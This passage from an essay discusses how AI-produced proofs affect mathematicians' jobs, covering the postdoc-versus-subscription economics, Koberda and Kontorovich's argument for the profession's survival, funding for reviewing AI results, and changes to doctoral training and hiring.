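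An administrator who wanted only proofs would probably already choose the AI. OpenAI's October results cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 each in computing, and Litt says existing systems can produce fairly good results for a few extra dollars. Famous problems can cost far more. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the 130 billion tokens that OpenAI's agents produced on Navier–Stokes would cost $1.3 million, enough to pay the imaginary postdoc for more than 30 years.

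But besides proving theorems, postdocs run seminars, help doctoral students, and bring ideas from one department to another. Universities will also choose their next professors from among them. A department that replaced all its postdocs with subscriptions would save money this year, but if every department did so, there would be hardly anyone to hire in ten years, which could be terrible for mathematics. The administrator's choice could still make sense for one university, because no single department has much reason to pay for a supply of professors that all the others share.

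### Would people still want to learn from mathematicians?

In *The Dialectical Theorem* (2026), Thomas Koberda of the University of Virginia and Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers try to show that mathematics would survive as a profession even if AI became better than people at every part of it. In their conversation, Kontorovich makes most of the argument, and Koberda, who sometimes lies awake worrying about mathematicians' jobs, raises most of the objections.

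They assume, for the sake of argument, that AI alone can solve anything that people and AI could solve together, though neither thinks this is true yet. They also assume that AI asks better questions and explains the answers better than any person. Kontorovich even supposes that governments, companies and charities stop paying for human research. He still expects demand for mathematicians, for three reasons.

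Kontorovich assumes that people who can think deeply and at length have richer lives, though not necessarily more money. Koberda asks why this would still hold when machines do the thinking. Koberda would justify it by saying that people need to understand important subjects well enough to judge what the machines are doing. Kontorovich has no deeper justification and takes the assumption as an axiom.

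He also assumes that pure mathematics is one of the best ways to learn to think like that. His evidence is that Abraham Lincoln reportedly studied Euclid at home until he knew what it meant to "demonstrate" something. The story is weak evidence, and a philosopher could tell a similar one about Plato. Koberda wonders why anyone would choose such a frustrating path if there were others. Kontorovich replies that mathematics just has to be a good path, not the only one.

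His third assumption is that most people who want to learn deep mathematics will want to learn it from other people. He cites the unpopularity of remote schooling during the COVID-19 pandemic, when children had live teachers but saw them on a screen. Koberda replies that a future AI might be better company than any human. Remote schooling didn't test that possibility, but its unpopularity suggests that students value being in the same room as their teacher, which a chatbot can't offer either.

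If all three assumptions hold, students will keep paying to learn from expert mathematicians, and some institution will have to employ those experts and train their successors. Kontorovich calls any such institution a university, even if it is not one that exists today.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds because it doesn't specify how many mathematicians there will be. A handful of flourishing departments would be enough to make it true. It also relies on students who want deep mathematics, while many of a department's students only need to pass calculus. If AI took over those courses, departments could shrink drastically even if all the assumptions held. A university might also keep its human teachers but give them no time for research. Kontorovich expects demand for mathematicians to grow, but he doesn't rely on this hope in his argument.

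The two disagree most about what would happen if universities wrongly closed their mathematics departments. Kontorovich compares this to letting children skip their times tables because calculators exist. Some schools tried that, he says, and their pupils suffered. He expects universities that keep their mathematicians to do better, and the others to notice. Koberda answers that this could take decades, by which time the chain of teachers and students may have broken. Koberda's argument seems stronger, because Kontorovich's depends on universities deciding independently, and they read the same headlines and face many of the same budget pressures.

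### Other reasons for optimism

Etingof and Gerovitch rely less on axioms. They expect mathematicians to decide which questions matter, interpret AI's results for everyone else, and apply mathematics to more things, including AI safety. They think mathematicians are better placed than people in many other intellectual professions, but say nobody can make a meaningful long-term prediction.

They add that mathematics PhDs who leave universities have historically had excellent job prospects. This eases worries about unemployment, but not about academic careers. Those prospects also may not last, since a graduate who planned to fall back on software would be moving to another field that AI is changing quickly.

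Jeremy Avigad is optimistic too. In an October guest post on Terence Tao's blog, he describes meeting people from technology startups who were surprised that he found mathematicians' responses to AI "generally positive and encouraging". The post opens with the philosopher Howard Stein's remark that mathematics changed so profoundly in the nineteenth century that it had a second birth. That is a good precedent for change in the subject, but it is less helpful on jobs, because people still had to do the new mathematics.

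Other guests on the blog went further. Amit Sahai makes his forecast in the title of *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians* (2026), although he says AI systems are already producing "beautiful new ideas" and that everyone will soon know how it feels to be unable to keep up. Po-Shen Loh begins *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?* (2026) by saying that every industry will have more jobs than people to do them. Tao called the future "quite bright" at Harvard, according to FAS Current's *In a dark moment for mathematics* (2026).

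These optimists could be right, but most already have established careers. The profession could be thriving in 20 years and still have no jobs for this year's graduates. In the summer, Avigad acknowledged to Understanding AI that younger mathematicians were generally more anxious because they were less established.

### Proof digestion as a job

If machines produce more proofs than anyone can read, people who can make them understandable will have plenty of work. OpenAI's non-sofic group filled the gap between a 2016 paper by Gábor Kun and a 2019 paper by Kun and Andreas Thom. Kun and Thom quickly published a follow-up that simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had emerged when people engaged with the proof, and that AI was not yet doing this part.

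Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a human version of the unit distance proof, noticed a related weakness in the models, which explained the easy steps at length and rushed through the hard ones. A good human writer does the opposite, so people clearly had something to add in August.

Whether this will support a career depends on how long the weakness lasts. In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians* (2026), Fernando Borretti predicts that AI will do all the jobs people hope to keep better than they can, including teaching AI's results and organizing them into theories. He also doubts that anyone will need human-readable explanations. He expects AI systems to discover the mathematics and other AI systems to use it for science and engineering. Companies that stop to let people understand each step will, he predicts, lose to those that don't.

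Kontorovich takes nearly the opposite view. He thinks mathematics has no value until it is in somebody's head, and compares a database of unread theorems to thousands of moving stories that nobody reads. This raises the question of who would pay the electricity bill. Borretti's answer for useful mathematics is that a company will pay for a better battery whether or not its staff understand the theorem behind it. Koberda sees this problem, which is one reason he wants the assumptions to include people's need to judge machines. Kontorovich's point is more convincing for pure mathematics without applications, though that is also the kind of mathematics the fewest customers pay for.

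For now, AI companies are providing some of the money. On October 15 the Simons Foundation (2026), a major private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with the rapid rise of AI in their field. The money will support mathematicians who evaluate AI-produced research, and OpenAI has pledged $5 million of it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026).

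Critics can fairly object that this will create few lasting posts. If a permanent professor costs $150,000 a year and an endowment can safely pay out 4% of its value annually, endowing one post takes $3.75 million, so $15 million would pay for four. Spent on temporary work instead, the money could employ 50 full-time mathematicians for three years, if each costs $100,000 a year. But the $15 million includes "resources" as well as funding, so less may be available for salaries.

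OpenAI's October collection still had 719 manuscripts after three withdrawals. If each took one mathematician two months to digest, the whole collection would take about 120 years of work and cost $12 million, so a single release could use up most of the program.

Larger sums are available for science that uses AI. In November, the Simons Foundation's *New $70M Philanthropic Effort Creates 120 Research Positions Across New York* (2026) announced more than 120 early-career posts for scientific discovery with AI. The posts are not specifically for mathematics and would suit some mathematicians much better than others. The foundation's *Targeted Grants to Math+AI Institutes* (2026) also invited applications from institutes that combine mathematics and AI, with a deadline of December 1, the day of the KQED program.

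Proof digestion would be more secure as part of an ordinary professor's job, with teaching paying much of the salary, but departments would have to hire and promote people for it. *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) proposes that they give "motivated explanations" the kind of academic credit they have given to proofs of open problems. Grant Sanderson's 3Blue1Brown videos explain advanced mathematics to millions of people. His proposal would also make the work more attractive to the many young mathematicians who said in the MIT survey that they would leave if digestion were all that remained.

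### How beginners become experts

All these jobs need experts, who must first be trained. AI can now quickly solve the small problems on which doctoral students learn to do research, as many survey respondents feared.

Kontorovich tells his students that it makes sense to use a forklift to load a truck but not to lift weights at the gym. He compares homework to the gym, because nobody needs the answers, and a thesis problem to the truck, because the aim is new mathematics. Koberda finds this too simple. A first research problem is supposed to produce a result and make the student better at research. If AI does the work, the result may be excellent and the student no better at research.

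John Urschel, who played professional football for the Baltimore Ravens before becoming an MIT mathematician, also compares learning to exercise. In an interview with Abazorius (2026), in *Q&A*, he says that people who don't struggle with material on their own can get "the impression of learning without actually learning". Urschel has used AI himself, for two recent papers on problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. One concerns the worst-case behavior of Gaussian elimination, the standard method of solving many linear equations at once.

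But Urschel finished his doctorate in 2021, and the other mathematicians who get impressive results with AI also mostly learned mathematics without it. Even Vasiliy Neckrasov, a doctoral student at Brandeis who pays $200 a month for Codex, told Understanding AI that he first pictures the whole project and the methods he wants, then asks the AI to fill in the details. Nobody yet knows whether students who have used powerful AI since their first week of graduate school will learn to form such a picture, because none of them has had time to finish.

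Kontorovich already sees a problem with some of his students, who bring him arguments from AI and can't answer basic questions about them. He says that before AI, students also presented arguments they couldn't explain, but perhaps less often.

One remedy is to divide training into work with AI and work without it. A beginner could still build skill by spending months on a problem that AI has already solved, as piano students do by practicing pieces that others have recorded better. Koberda suggests a smaller exercise, in which students who have used AI to understand a proof wait a few days and then try to reconstruct it alone. Getting stuck shows them what they still need to learn.

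AI can also make learning easier without removing the useful struggle. Neckrasov used to face a 500-page textbook without knowing if any of it would help him. Now AI directs him to the relevant parts, and he is more motivated to read them. Supervisors will need to distinguish this from having AI do the thinking, and some have begun writing rules. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) cites October recommendations for doctoral students and supervisors by a group of researchers in symplectic geometry, a field that grew out of the mathematics of motion.

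If the training of mathematicians fails, the loss may be hard to see at first, because the number of published theorems will keep rising. Timothy Gowers fears there will be a vast literature that no community of experts understands. Most of mathematics would then be like the papers that already go unread in libraries.

### Hiring people for what they understand

Doctoral students learn what hiring committees reward, so changes to training will have little effect unless hiring changes too. Etingof and Gerovitch want committees to rely more on talks, discussion, mentoring and collaborative work, and to stop treating papers alone as decisive. Koberda and Kontorovich similarly argue that, now that AI can write good papers, one of the best ways for people to show they understand a subject is to explain it aloud and answer questions.

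*Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI* describes how this could work in an oral exam. After a student states a theorem, the examiner asks what goes wrong without one of its conditions. For example, a continuous function on the numbers from 0 to 1, including both ends, always has a largest value. Without the ends, it may not have one, since f(x) = x gets as close to 1 as anyone likes but never reaches it. Students who have only memorized the theorem may not find that example, even if they can recite the proof.

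Kontorovich thinks a few minutes of a job talk are enough to expose someone who has not done the work. But committees first have to decide who gets to give one. If 400 people apply for a post, interviewing each for half an hour would take 200 hours. Committees will probably still use papers and recommendation letters to make a shortlist, and AI has made papers least reliable at that stage.

Talks also favor people who are confident, charming or native speakers of the language. Koberda suggests clear standards and several evaluators, but admits he has no good fix. Kontorovich expects departments that choose people for the wrong reasons to fall in the rankings. That might eventually push departments to choose better, but it wouldn't help the candidates they had already rejected.

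In *What should we tell our students?*, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo (2026) advises worried students to "keep calm and carry on studying math." He was answering an undergraduate who had wanted an academic career and no longer knew what to do. An undergraduate has several years to see how hiring changes. Students who applied for jobs in the autumn of 2026 had chosen their thesis problems when proving a new theorem was still the best way to get hired, and they had to apply before departments had agreed on what would replace it.
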